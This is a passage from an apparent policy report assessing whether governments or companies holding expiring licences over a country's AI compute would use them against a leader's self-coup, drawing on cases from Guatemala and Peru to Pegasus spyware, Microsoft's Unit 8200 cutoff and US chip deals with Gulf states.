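Serrano seems to have learned from this leniency. *Challenges to Democracy in the Andes* (Cameron and Jaramillo, 2022) describes Fujimori's self-coup as a template for Serrano's. Martínez says Serrano did not fear sanctions because foreign pressure on Peru and Haiti had seemed futile. A keyholder that forgives one partner may therefore encourage another to seize power, and it could easily overlook this risk when it considers only the case in front of it.

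### Gambia, Senegal and South Korea

Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled Gambia since 1994, lost the presidential election of December 2016, conceded, and then changed his mind. ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states, threatened to remove him by force. The winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January 2017, and regional troops crossed the border the same day. Gambia's army chief had said his men would not fight them. Jammeh accepted exile two days later.

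Jammeh's removal shows that foreign governments can reverse a self-coup even after several weeks, though in this case they used soldiers rather than sanctions. Jammeh was also a poor ally to Senegal, the neighbour that led the intervention, so Senegal took some military risk in removing him but did not lose a valued partner.

South Korea is a better example of a friendly government. President Yoon Suk Yeol had improved relations with Japan at American urging, and about 28,500 American troops were stationed there. He declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to end it. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. The Assembly impeached him 11 days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

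American officials said they had received no warning and expressed grave concern. They later called Yoon's decision a bad misjudgement and postponed some defence meetings. This was more criticism than they often direct at an ally, even though South Korea's opposition was less supportive of their policies on China and Japan. But the Assembly had already acted against Yoon, so they did not have to choose between supporting the country's constitution and keeping good relations with its government. They might have criticised him less if he had looked likely to win.

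A compute veto would probably have made no difference in those six hours. Even with three-day licences, any given licence would have had only a one-in-twelve chance of expiring during a six-hour attempt at a random time.

Senegal's own institutions also stopped President Macky Sall when he postponed the 2024 election shortly before the vote. The Constitutional Council overturned the delay as opposition protests grew, and the United States and others called for a prompt election. An opposition candidate won the election in March. As in South Korea, foreign governments supported resistance that had begun inside the country.

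### Brazil in 2022 and 2025

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, spent much of his last two years in office claiming without evidence that the country's voting machines were open to fraud. The Biden administration began objecting long before the election. Reuters later reported that the CIA director had told Bolsonaro's senior aides in 2021 to stop casting doubt on the system. In July 2022 Bolsonaro summoned foreign ambassadors to hear his claims, and the American embassy answered that Brazil's elections were a model for the world. That month the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told a regional meeting in Brasília that armed forces must answer to civilians. The US Senate urged the administration to review relations with Brazil if anyone took power there undemocratically.

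Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won narrowly in October, and President Biden congratulated him the same night. Brazilian prosecutors later showed that Bolsonaro had discussed a draft decree to overturn the result with the heads of the armed forces. The navy commander was willing to go along, but the army and air force commanders refused. American warnings gave them one more reason to refuse, since Brazil's forces train with the United States and buy its equipment. No one can know how much the warnings mattered compared with the commanders' respect for the law or their doubts that the plan would work.

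Biden had little to lose by issuing these warnings. Bolsonaro had been close to Donald Trump and slow to recognise Biden's victory, so he was more a friend of the previous American government than of Biden's. Biden's officials disagreed with Lula about several things, but they could work with him.

In July 2025 Trump, now president again, announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and demanded that Bolsonaro's trial for the attempted coup end immediately. Later that month his administration imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice in charge of the case, under a law intended for human rights abusers and corrupt officials. The court still convicted Bolsonaro in September and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison.

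The United States then gradually backed down. Trump had exempted hundreds of products from the start, including aircraft and orange juice. In November he removed the additional tariff from Brazilian coffee and beef, which had become more expensive in American shops. Bolsonaro began serving his sentence that month. In December the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes, days after Brazil's lower house approved a bill to shorten Bolsonaro's sentence. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the remaining tariff did not authorise tariffs.

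In 2022 the United States warned Brazil's officers not to help Bolsonaro keep power, and in 2025 it punished Brazil for putting him on trial. American interests in Brazil had changed little in that time. The main difference was who governed the United States. A 20-year agreement making the United States a keyholder would cover five presidential terms.

If the United States had held a veto over Brazil's compute in 2025, it could have threatened to withhold licence renewals until the court dropped the case. The veto would then have protected the man accused of the coup. Withholding renewals might also have been easier to sustain than a tariff on coffee, which American shoppers notice. But the episode is reassuring in one way, because Brazil's judges continued the case despite heavy pressure from a much larger country.

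### Comparing the cases

| Case | Alternative acceptable abroad? | Speed | Resistance at home | Other backers | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1993 | Yes | New president within two weeks | Courts, press, church, then business and the army | None of importance | Low |
| Peru, 1992 | No serious candidate | Promise of elections after six weeks | Weak | Japan sympathetic | High |
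| Gambia, 2016–17 | Yes, the election winner | Exile about six weeks after he withdrew his concession | Voters; army unwilling to fight | None of importance | Moderate (troops) |
| South Korea, 2024 | Yes, with some policy differences | About six hours | Parliament and crowds | None of importance | Barely tested |
| Brazil, 2022 | Yes | Warnings more than a year ahead | Courts, army and air force chiefs | None of importance | Low |

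Resistance at home matches the outcome most clearly, since it was strong wherever the leader failed and weak in Peru, where he largely succeeded. The speed of the foreign response explains less, because the United States cut off Peru's aid within a day. The other factors are hard to separate, because Peru also had the least credible alternative and the most sympathetic outside power, and Washington had the most to lose there. With only five cases, nobody can say which of these mattered most.

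Foreign governments may therefore be most willing to use a veto when domestic resistance already gives refusal a high chance of working (*p* in the keyholder's calculation). A successor who would keep the bases open also makes refusal less risky. None of the five cases shows a government giving up a great deal to stop a valuable partner.

Guatemala is still encouraging, because the trade threat appears to have turned business leaders against the self-coup. AI might make this harder to repeat, because a leader who relied on it would have fewer supporters for a foreign threat to turn. A compute veto could stop the AI, but the foreign veto-holder would have to use the veto with little resistance inside the country to encourage it. Washington faced roughly that situation in Peru.

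### What condemnation does to a coup leader

Foreign reactions seem to affect how long coup leaders last. In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) compared data on domestic and international responses to coups with how long each new leader stayed in office. They expected negative reactions to shorten a leader's time in office, and found that international responses strongly influenced it, especially those from powerful actors. They also found tentative evidence that reactions from individual states mattered most during the Cold War and those from international organisations mattered most afterwards. This is mildly encouraging for a veto held by a group of countries.

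Condemnation can also make a new leader more repressive. Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that a coup leader with support from foreign democracies has a reason to hold elections, to keep that support and gain legitimacy at home. They argue that a leader whom those democracies condemn has less to gain from elections and tends towards authoritarian rule to survive. Their results indicate that foreign actors play an important part in how democratic regimes become after coups.

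Some of that pattern may arise because foreign governments are more likely to condemn someone who already looks like a would-be dictator. Both studies also concern coups, whereas a president carrying out a self-coup has often held elections already and is now trying to escape their consequences. Rewarding that president in the hope of a better election later seems riskier than rewarding a general who has promised to hand power back to civilians.

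The two findings are compatible, because condemnation may both shorten a leader's rule and make it harsher while it lasts. A keyholder's failed refusal could therefore do more harm than no refusal. A leader who knew when the chips would stop working might use them before then to find and arrest as many opponents as possible.

A keyholder could reduce this danger by saying exactly what the leader must do to get the licence back. Writing about sanctions in general, the Council on Foreign Relations says they give the most leverage when there is a credible threat to impose them or a credible promise to lift them if the leader meets specific conditions. Peru's experience suggests those conditions need to cover more than elections. American and OAS officials could also have insisted that Fujimori reinstate the judges before the loan went ahead.

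### Is early pressure more effective?

The Council concludes in its 2026 guide that outside leverage is weaker once a new ruler has consolidated power. Guatemala fits this well, and Haiti fits it in a different way. Foreign governments failed to reverse Haiti's 1991 coup quickly, and the junta agreed to go only after three years, when an American-led force was about to land. Niger's junta also outlasted foreign pressure after its 2023 coup.

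The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of acting early. Power grabs that remain unconsolidated after a week often face resistance at home, and many of those would fail without foreign pressure. In December 2022, President Pedro Castillo of Peru attempted a power grab that lasted only a few hours. Foreign governments called for constitutional order, but his cabinet, the army and the courts had rejected his decree, so early foreign pressure had little to do with his fall.

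Foreign pressure sometimes helps even after a ruler is firmly established. General Augusto Pinochet had ruled Chile for more than 14 years when the United States suspended its trade preferences in February 1988. The threat to exports weakened business support for him, and in October voters rejected another term in a plebiscite that was already due that year. The American decision was one influence among many. Still, an established ruler can be vulnerable when a fixed date is approaching, and an expiring operating licence would create such dates every few days or months.

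The Council's advice to act at the first signs of democratic erosion, before any coup, is bolder. Brazil in 2021 and 2022 offers some support for it, as does Peru in late 1989, when part of the army seemed to be plotting against President Alan García. According to McClintock, the American embassy only restated its commitment to democracy, which was apparently enough to stop the plotting.

In Guatemala, prosecutors and their allies tried to keep the president-elect, Bernardo Arévalo, from taking office after his surprise victory in 2023. Americas Quarterly reports that in December 2023 the State Department banned nearly 300 Guatemalans, including business leaders, from travelling to the United States and hinted at economic sanctions. The bans covered about two-thirds of the members of Guatemala's Congress, many of whom owned assets in the United States, according to The Nation (2024). Arévalo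 took office in January 2024 after large protests by Indigenous groups. Unlike a refusal to license a country's chips, the bans fell mainly on the people trying to keep him out of office.

Acting this early is politically difficult, and the evidence is weak. If the warning works, officials have nothing to show for having offended a partner. Washington did not comment when Fujimori's third-term law passed, although it had four years to object before he had to run under it.

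Officials may find it just as easy to avoid acting later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Do About Coups* suggests that future American governments might suspend aid where a coup looks reversible and continue it where the new rulers look secure. That would be a reasonable way to avoid futile penalties, but a leader who expected keyholders to do the same would try to look secure before the next licence was due.

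## What have states done with vetoes over a partner's weapons and spyware?

The foreign governments that opposed the self-coups in Guatemala and Peru threatened to withhold money or trade benefits. A compute veto would instead deny the leader a specific tool that he or she was using or wanted. Governments already have vetoes like this over weapons and spyware, and cloud companies have them over the computing they rent out. Recent examples involve fighter jets for Turkey, spyware for Saudi Arabia and cloud services for an Israeli intelligence unit.

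### Fighter jets for Turkey

Germany, Britain, Italy and Spain jointly produce the Eurofighter Typhoon, and all four must agree before any of them exports it. Turkey asked for 40 of the jets in March 2023. Britain led the negotiations, and Germany held out longest. In October 2024 the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, accepted that Britain could negotiate with Turkey. The next month Turkish officials announced that Germany had approved the sale, according to Al-Monitor's *New German government to decide on Eurofighter sale to Turkey*.

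On 19 March 2025 Turkish police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's strongest rival. Four days later a court jailed him on corruption charges, which he denies. His party held its presidential primary the same day, and 15.5 million people voted for him. This was democratic erosion rather than a self-coup, because Erdoğan had not closed parliament or cancelled an election. A foreign government that wanted to ignore it could say it was a matter for the Turkish courts.

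The German business newspaper Handelsblatt reported in mid-April that Scholz's outgoing government had blocked the sale, largely because of the arrest. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the government's discussions. According to a summary by the Greek news site Protothema (2025), Scholz's Social Democrats wanted to use the jets as leverage to get İmamoğlu released. The Christian Democrats, about to take over the chancellery, stressed the interests of Germany's partners.

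German officials gave a different account within a week. Tim-Niklas Wentzel, an economy ministry spokesman, said the caretaker government had made no decision on the jets and would leave decisions on major arms exports to the next government, led by Friedrich Merz. The pro-government Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported his remarks in *German government denies blocking Eurofighter sales to Türkiye* (2025), and unnamed German officials told Al-Monitor much the same.

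Both accounts could be true. If ministers agreed among themselves not to approve the sale before leaving office, Handelsblatt's sources could fairly call that a veto, and Wentzel could truthfully say there had been no decision. Either way, Turkey got no permit. In To Vima, Ronald Meinardus, a researcher at the Greek think tank ELIAMEP, advised treating the report with caution because its sources were anonymous and people with political interests often leak selectively about arms deals. He added that outgoing German governments usually avoid binding their successors, which he took as a strong sign that Merz had agreed to the block.

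Some reports also named the wrong decision-maker. FDD's *'Attack on Democracy'* (2025), from a Washington think tank, attributes the block to Germany's parliament, as does the Hürriyet Daily News headline *German parliament vetoes Eurofighter sale to Türkiye*, although the article correctly names the caretaker government. Parliament does not vote on such exports. The Federal Security Council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by the chancellor, decides on them in secret. This secrecy makes it hard to establish why Germany held up the sale, and it weakens *N*, the benefit of being seen to uphold the rule, because voters cannot tell which minister objected or why.

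On 23 July, when İmamoğlu had been in jail for four months, the German government confirmed that it had approved the export. Britain and Turkey signed a preliminary agreement in Istanbul the same day.

### Why Germany held up the sale, and why it stopped

İmamoğlu's arrest can explain at most about four of the 28 months between Turkey's request and the approval, because Turkey had already waited two years for an answer when police arrested him.

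News agencies gave different reasons for Germany's earlier resistance to the Eurofighter sale. Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025) attributes it to tensions between Turkey and Greece, while AFP's *Germany approves Eurofighter jet delivery to Turkey* (2025) points to the quarrel between Turkey and Germany over Israel's war in Gaza. Neither mentions İmamoğlu's arrest as a cause. According to Meinardus, many commentators in Turkey thought Germany was acting for Israel and using the arrest as a pretext, though he doubted anyone would ever confirm this.

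Germany had become more willing to arm Turkey before the arrest. In 2024 it issued 121 individual licences for arms exports to Turkey, according to the Bundestag's *Deutsche Rüstungsexporte an die Türkei vor dem Hintergrund der Außenpolitik des NATO-Partners* (2025), a government reply to opposition members. They were worth about €231 million, the first annual total above €100 million since 2011. In the reply, the government declined to say whether Germany's partners had pressed it to allow the Eurofighter sale. Meinardus describes Germany's approval in late 2024 as permission to start technical talks, which would explain how Turkey could announce an approval that the old coalition never formally gave.

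This makes a democratic motive in April more believable, because relations had been improving and something seems to have interrupted that. Scholz had condemned the arrest more sharply than most Western leaders. But the conditions Germany is known to have discussed before approving the sale had nothing to do with İmamoğlu, who stayed in jail. Harici's *Germany approves sale of 40 Eurofighter jets to Türkiye, reports Spiegel* relays that Turkey promised to use the jets only within NATO and not against another member, which would include Greece, and that Germany consulted the Greek prime minister first.

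Germany's change of government helped end the delay. Merz had called Turkey indispensable to NATO's defence before he was elected, and the Greens, the strongest critics of arms sales to Turkey, went into opposition. But the Social Democrats stayed in government, and two of their ministers sat on the council that approved the sale in July. If the party had wanted İmamoğlu's release in April, it had since accepted less.

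The news magazine Der Spiegel reported that Merz had also given in to pressure from Keir Starmer, the British prime minister. The project was expected to support about 20,000 jobs in Britain, and Starmer needed German consent for it. When several governments hold vetoes over the same product, those that want to sell will press the one that refuses. The same could happen with AI chips, whose makers and suppliers are spread across several allied countries. The refusing government would then have to count a quarrel with its allies as part of *C*, the immediate cost of refusing.

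İmamoğlu did not want the veto. In April he wrote from prison that Turkey was "bigger than Erdoğan" and asked the incoming German government to reverse it (Turkish Minute, 2025). He may have meant it, since Turkey's air force was ageing and he hoped to govern the country. He also could hardly have campaigned for president while being blamed for Turkey losing its fighter jets. An opposition leader whose country was about to lose its data centres would have the same reason to object, and a keyholder looking for an excuse to renew the operating licence could quote the objection.

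In April 2025, Yaşar Aydın of the German research institute SWP argued in *Die Türkei auf dem Weg zur Autokratie* (2025) that Turkey could avoid full autocracy only if the opposition's resistance won broad and lasting support, political instability threatened economic growth, and the European Union responded jointly. But Italy and Spain, the other EU members in the consortium, did not join Germany in holding back. İmamoğlu was still in pre-trial detention in November 2026, according to Medyascope's *Corruption trial targeting imprisoned Istanbul Mayor resumes* (2026). In October, police had raided the country's most-watched news channel hours before he was due to begin his defence.

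### Why blocking a future delivery is easier

Germany's refusal could not by itself have stopped the move against İmamoğlu, because the police and judges who carried it out did not need fighter jets. When Turkey signed for 20 new Typhoons in October 2025, the first delivery was planned for 2030. So *p*, the chance that refusal stops the power grab, was close to zero unless Erdoğan cared enough about the aircraft to free his main rival. If Germany's motive was democratic, it was mostly expressing disapproval. A keyholder that could switch off the AI a leader was using would have a much better reason to refuse, but refusing would also do much more damage.

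Inaction would also have a different effect. A government that makes no decision on an aircraft sale leaves things as they are, but one that let an operating licence expire would shut down a partner's data centres. Outgoing ministers who wanted to leave their successors a free choice would probably renew, so a leader planning a self-coup could wait until an important keyholder was between governments. Two three-month licences could have come up for renewal between the collapse of Scholz's coalition in November 2024 and Merz taking office in May 2025.

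Germany refused Saudi Arabia for much longer. It stopped most arms exports there in late 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. It also opposed the sale of more Eurofighter Typhoons until January 2024, when it dropped its objection, citing Saudi Arabia's help in shooting down missiles fired at Israel. Germany could keep refusing for five years partly because Saudi Arabia kept the 72 Typhoons it already had and flew them throughout.

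### The spyware licence for Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's access to Pegasus is a closer parallel to an operating licence, because the Saudis were already using the tool and needed permission to keep it working. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, can break into a phone and copy its contents without the owner clicking on anything. Israel's defence ministry must approve every foreign sale, as it does for weapons.

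Saudi Arabia bought Pegasus in 2017 for $55 million. The crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, began an extensive crackdown on his opponents later that year, according to The Washington Institute's *Gulf Cyber Cooperation with Israel*. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported on 1 October 2018 that someone had used Pegasus against Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who had been in touch with Khashoggi. Khashoggi was murdered the next day. Abdulaziz later alleged in a lawsuit that information from his phone had contributed to the decision to kill Khashoggi. NSO's chief executive denied that anyone had targeted Khashoggi with its products.

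NSO itself was the first to refuse, cancelling its Saudi contracts in 2018 even though the Israeli government and the Trump administration had encouraged it to work there, according to Israel Defense's *Israeli Defense Ministry approved export of offensive cyber technology to Gulf states*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Some months later Novalpina, a British private equity firm, bought NSO, and business with the Saudis continued. The Saudis also had other suppliers, including Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, which signed at least one contract with them after 2018.

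The second refusal came from the state, when Israel's defence ministry declined to renew the expired Saudi licence because the Saudis had abused the spyware. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti described it in The New York Times Magazine in January 2022, and The Times of Israel's *Saudi crown prince called Netanyahu to renew kingdom's NSO spyware license* gives the fullest summary. Without a licence NSO could not do routine maintenance, and the Saudi systems began to crash. The crown prince's aides called NSO, the ministry and Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, without success. The crown prince then telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister.

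Netanyahu reportedly had not known about the problem and told the ministry to fix it at once. That night an official called NSO's operations room and asked it to switch the Saudi systems back on. The compliance officer on duty refused to act without a signed licence, but agreed to accept an email instead after hearing that the order came from Netanyahu. Pegasus was soon running again in Saudi Arabia, and a courier brought the stamped permit the next morning.

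Cryptography would have prevented the shortcut, because an email could not have restored service without the private key. But the ministry was ready to issue a proper permit by morning, so this would have delayed the Saudis by a night at most. The officials who reviewed the licence had refused it because of the customer's conduct, but they worked for a prime minister who judged the customer on what it could do for Israel. Leaving the decision to a technical office protects a veto only if the head of government cannot overrule that office with a telephone call.

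### What Israel gained from renewing

The investigation reported that Saudi Arabia opened its airspace to Israeli flights in return. Netanyahu was pursuing the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements in which several Arab states established formal relations with Israel. Flights from Israel to the Gulf would have been much less practical without a route over Saudi Arabia. If the report is right, Israel traded its signature for a concession, as a friendly keyholder has good reason to do.

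The summaries disagree about when this happened. The Times of Israel puts the call before the announcement of the accords in August 2020, and The Jerusalem Post also says Netanyahu renewed the licence hoping to win the crown prince's gratitude before the signing in September. According to Ynetnews, whose sister newspaper employs Bergman, the ministry refused the renewal about a month after Israel had signed. The timing matters because the first Israeli airliner crossed Saudi Arabia on 31 August. Before then, the crown prince could have offered to open his airspace in exchange for the licence. By October, he could only have threatened to close it again, and Netanyahu would have been protecting an agreement he already had.

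Netanyahu's office called it "a complete lie" that he had offered the systems to foreign leaders in exchange for a political or other achievement, and said that the defence ministry approved and supervised all such sales. The published denial does not directly address whether the crown prince called or who ordered the renewal. Netanyahu had been franker about the general problem in December 2018, when he said, in connection with Khashoggi's murder, that there was always a balance to strike between human rights and "realpolitik".

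Other evidence that Israel traded spyware for favours is suggestive but weaker. Robinson, in *How Israel's Pegasus Spyware Stoked the Surveillance Debate*, notes that Mexico and Panama began voting with Israel on some UN matters after getting Pegasus, though they may have had other reasons. Nearly every country that joined the Abraham Accords also received Pegasus. Israeli officials have denied any quid pro quo.

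The Pegasus case is an imperfect guide to how a veto-holder would respond to a self-coup. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it bought the spyware, so Israel had no constitutional government there to defend. Netanyahu probably had little to gain from stopping the abuse, and losing Pegasus would not have removed the crown prince from power. Israeli or other voters might be more troubled if a democratic partner slid into dictatorship. But the technical control worked as designers of expiring licences would want. When the permission lapsed, Pegasus began to fail and the crown prince badly wanted it back. That gave Israel strong leverage, which, by this account, it used to get an air route.

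In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist, which in effect stopped American companies from selling it important technology. A government further up the supply chain can therefore put pressure on a veto-holder it considers too lenient. In this case, though, the United States penalised the company rather than the Israeli officials who had issued the licences.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

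In the third case, a company withheld computing itself. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would lead a formal review and said that its standard terms forbade this use.

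On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

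Microsoft had promised customers privacy, so its reviewers did not look at the stored calls and instead read the company's own accounts, internal documents and messages. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking that promise. A keyholder asked to approve a secret computing job would similarly lack information, and a leader in the middle of a self-coup would probably be trying to silence the journalists and sources who could supply it.

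Microsoft could also turn off one unit's subscriptions without affecting hospitals, banks or the rest of the defence ministry. Operating licences tied to individual chips could be nearly as precise if each government office had its own machines, but a data centre usually serves many customers at once. Some of the storage was in the Netherlands, where Israeli soldiers could not seize the machines. A leader who rents computing abroad is therefore easier to cut off than one who has imported the chips.

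The shutdown came seven weeks after the Guardian story, and the review was public for most of that time. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, welcomed Microsoft's decision and said that neither Amazon nor Google had given a substantive answer to similar concerns. Microsoft could not stop the unit from finding another supplier. Moving a large archive is easier than replacing thousands of advanced AI chips, so a compute veto might be harder to evade.

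Microsoft's restrictions have lasted more than a year, compared with the four months Turkey waited after İmamoğlu's arrest. In June 2026, after the review, the company announced stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new ways for employees to report concerns (Adelson's Hebrew-language report *After the Storm Over the IDF and 8200*, 2026). The restrictions were narrow, but in October 2026 they were reportedly having an unintended effect. They were complicating the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, because they affected the authentication of six recordings (The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, 2026).

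### Companies as keyholders

Smith told employees that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decided which services to offer. Being a company gave Microsoft some freedom that a friendly state would not have had. It had no bases in Israel and no votes to win at the United Nations, so its *L* was mainly the Israeli business it could lose, and it kept most of that business. Its terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could present the decision as enforcing a contract rather than as judging an ally's war.

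The company was also under pressure from its own staff. Protesters, including some employees, had occupied Smith's office the month before, and the announcement was addressed to employees. Skilled engineers can resign and embarrass a company in front of other customers, which gives the company its own version of *N*. Diplomats also resign over policy, but foreign ministries rarely depend on them as heavily as companies depend on engineers. Staff pressure might weaken as AI takes over more of the engineers' work.

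A company's independence is limited, however. Its home government could order it to cut off a customer, or pressure it to keep serving one. It may also have offices and staff in the host country, where a usurper could arrest people, cancel contracts or confiscate data centres. A new owner can reverse the company's policy, as seems to have happened at NSO. And a company that refused a small part of one customer's business might not refuse a government that buys chips by the hundred thousand.

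Giving companies keys could also help one of them seize power, a danger that foreign governments do not pose in the same way. Forethought fears that the head of an AI company might seize power, and a company would be better placed to do so if it could switch off other people's compute as well as run its own. Even a well-meaning company would be using power over another country that no voter had given it. Whatever one thinks of the surveillance of Palestinians, a private firm decided which services an elected government's army could use, after a review that it had commissioned itself.

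### How long the refusals lasted

The United States removed Turkey from its F-35 stealth fighter programme in 2019 for buying the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared the S-400 would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35.

| Case | Who refused | Trigger | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35s for Turkey | US government | Purchase of Russian air defences | From 2019, still in force in 2025 | Not ended by then |
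| Eurofighters for Saudi Arabia | German government | Khashoggi's murder, war in Yemen | About five years | Saudi help against missiles fired at Israel |
| Eurofighters for Turkey | Outgoing German government, by veto or deferral | Reportedly İmamoğlu's arrest, after older disputes | Four months from the arrest | New German government and British pressure |
| Pegasus, 2018 | NSO | Khashoggi's murder | Some months | Sale of the company |
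| Pegasus, about 2020 | Israeli defence ministry | Abuse of the spyware | Unclear, but over within a night of the call | Reported order from Netanyahu |
| Azure for Unit 8200 | Microsoft | Press report of mass surveillance | More than a year | Not known to have ended |

The United States kept Turkey out of the F-35 programme for years because it saw a threat to its own aircraft. It did so despite Turkey's large army and NATO membership, two of Merz's reasons for wanting closer cooperation. This fits Aarne and Petrie's expectation that a veto works between states that fear for their own security. A keyholder could be just as stubborn if it thought a usurper's AI might one day threaten its own country, but might not be if it objected only to the treatment of a mayor.

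Refusing a partner can also encourage it to become self-sufficient. After being shut out of the F-35, Turkey turned to the Eurofighter and continued work on its own fighter, the Kaan. Daily Sabah reported in April 2025 that mass production was expected to start in 2028, and that past arms embargoes had pushed Turkey to build up its defence industry. Very few countries could become self-sufficient in advanced AI chips, at least for many years, but a self-coup in one that could would be among the most dangerous to the rest of the world.

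Less encouragingly, the refusals that lasted longest were also those where the customer could wait or find a substitute. Turkey went on flying its F-16s, Saudi Arabia had its existing Typhoons, and Unit 8200 had somewhere else to put its data. The ministry's refusal to renew the Pegasus licence seems to have hurt the customer most quickly, since working systems were failing, and it ended as soon as the crown prince reached Netanyahu. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is plausible, because a ruler has little reason to offer a large concession for something he can do without.

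A veto over all use of compute would be designed to do immediate damage, so a leader attempting a self-coup would call the keyholder's head of government when the chips were about to stop. If the Pegasus account is accurate, Netanyahu first heard about the licence from the man who wanted it renewed. A prime minister would find it harder to give in during that call after agreeing in advance to refuse and saying so publicly.

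## What do today's compute suppliers demand of friendly governments?

Governments that export AI chips already set terms in advance for the countries receiving them. The United States publishes more of its terms than other suppliers do, and its deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia show which risks American officials chose to write down when setting terms for partners they wanted to keep. The deals cannot show how Washington would treat a democracy during a self-coup, because both countries are monarchies that ban political parties and had no constitutional government to protect.

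### The Gulf deals of 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, just after the Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited how many advanced chips the UAE and Saudi Arabia could buy. In Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, the largest outside the United States. G42, an Emirati state-backed AI company, would build the campus, and American companies would run the data centres.

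The terms announced in the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) mostly concerned diversion, in which chips, or access to them, reach someone the seller has not approved. The UAE promised strict measures to prevent it. The two governments would tighten checks on customers and reserve the compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) mentions American security standards, easier entry for Emirati investment in the United States and a joint working group. An Emirati account, UAE Perspectives (2025), adds regular audits and oversight by both governments. The closest the terms come to limiting how the Emirati state may use the compute is a phrase in the framework about deploying AI infrastructure responsibly.

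Six months later, in November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi company. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and officials would keep checking that they did. The department did not publish the requirements, so they could include undisclosed limits on surveillance. The department said the sale was meant to promote American dominance in AI. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sale as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for later deals.

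Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes some of what happened in those six months. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. Officials worried about its reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei, and the Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. So Washington did withhold compute from a friendly government, and it used the delay to ask for money and security. Aarne and Petrie expect this kind of bargaining from states with a veto.

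### The July 2026 rule

By the summer of 2026 the UAE had supported the United States in a war against Iran, and Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in the UAE. On 10 July the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries that includes long-standing NATO allies. Emirati government agencies and some named companies can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence.

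The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, contains both the bureau's reasons and its conditions:

| Reason or condition | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Emirati help against Iran and its allies, including in the recent war | Military support |
| Status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 | Military support |
| Over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and a large trade | Money |
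| The UAE's own export controls, with an American control officer posted there | Diversion |
| Licence-free chips only for government agencies and named companies | Diversion |
| Approval of G42 and Core42, a related company, ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or obtain a new approval | Ownership and oversight |
| New applicants judged on US security and foreign policy interests, and on their record of compliance | Mostly diversion |
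| Older restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply | Weapons, foreign military intelligence, blacklisted buyers |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres.

None of these reasons or conditions concerns repression, elections or constitutional government, though an official could choose to read "foreign policy interests" as including them. The approval for government agencies covers the defence ministry and the armed forces and has no end date, while G42's lasts nine months. Stricter terms for a company make sense if the danger is that it will pass chips to China, but they mean the bureau has given the easiest access to the people best placed to carry out a power grab.

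G42's deadline is a little like an expiring operating licence, because its approval lapses if the bureau does nothing. But a lapse would only stop new deliveries. Chips already in G42's buildings would keep running, as they would if any ordinary export licence were refused. The condition for keeping the approval also concerns who owns the company, not what it does, and the bureau did not define "become U.S. companies".

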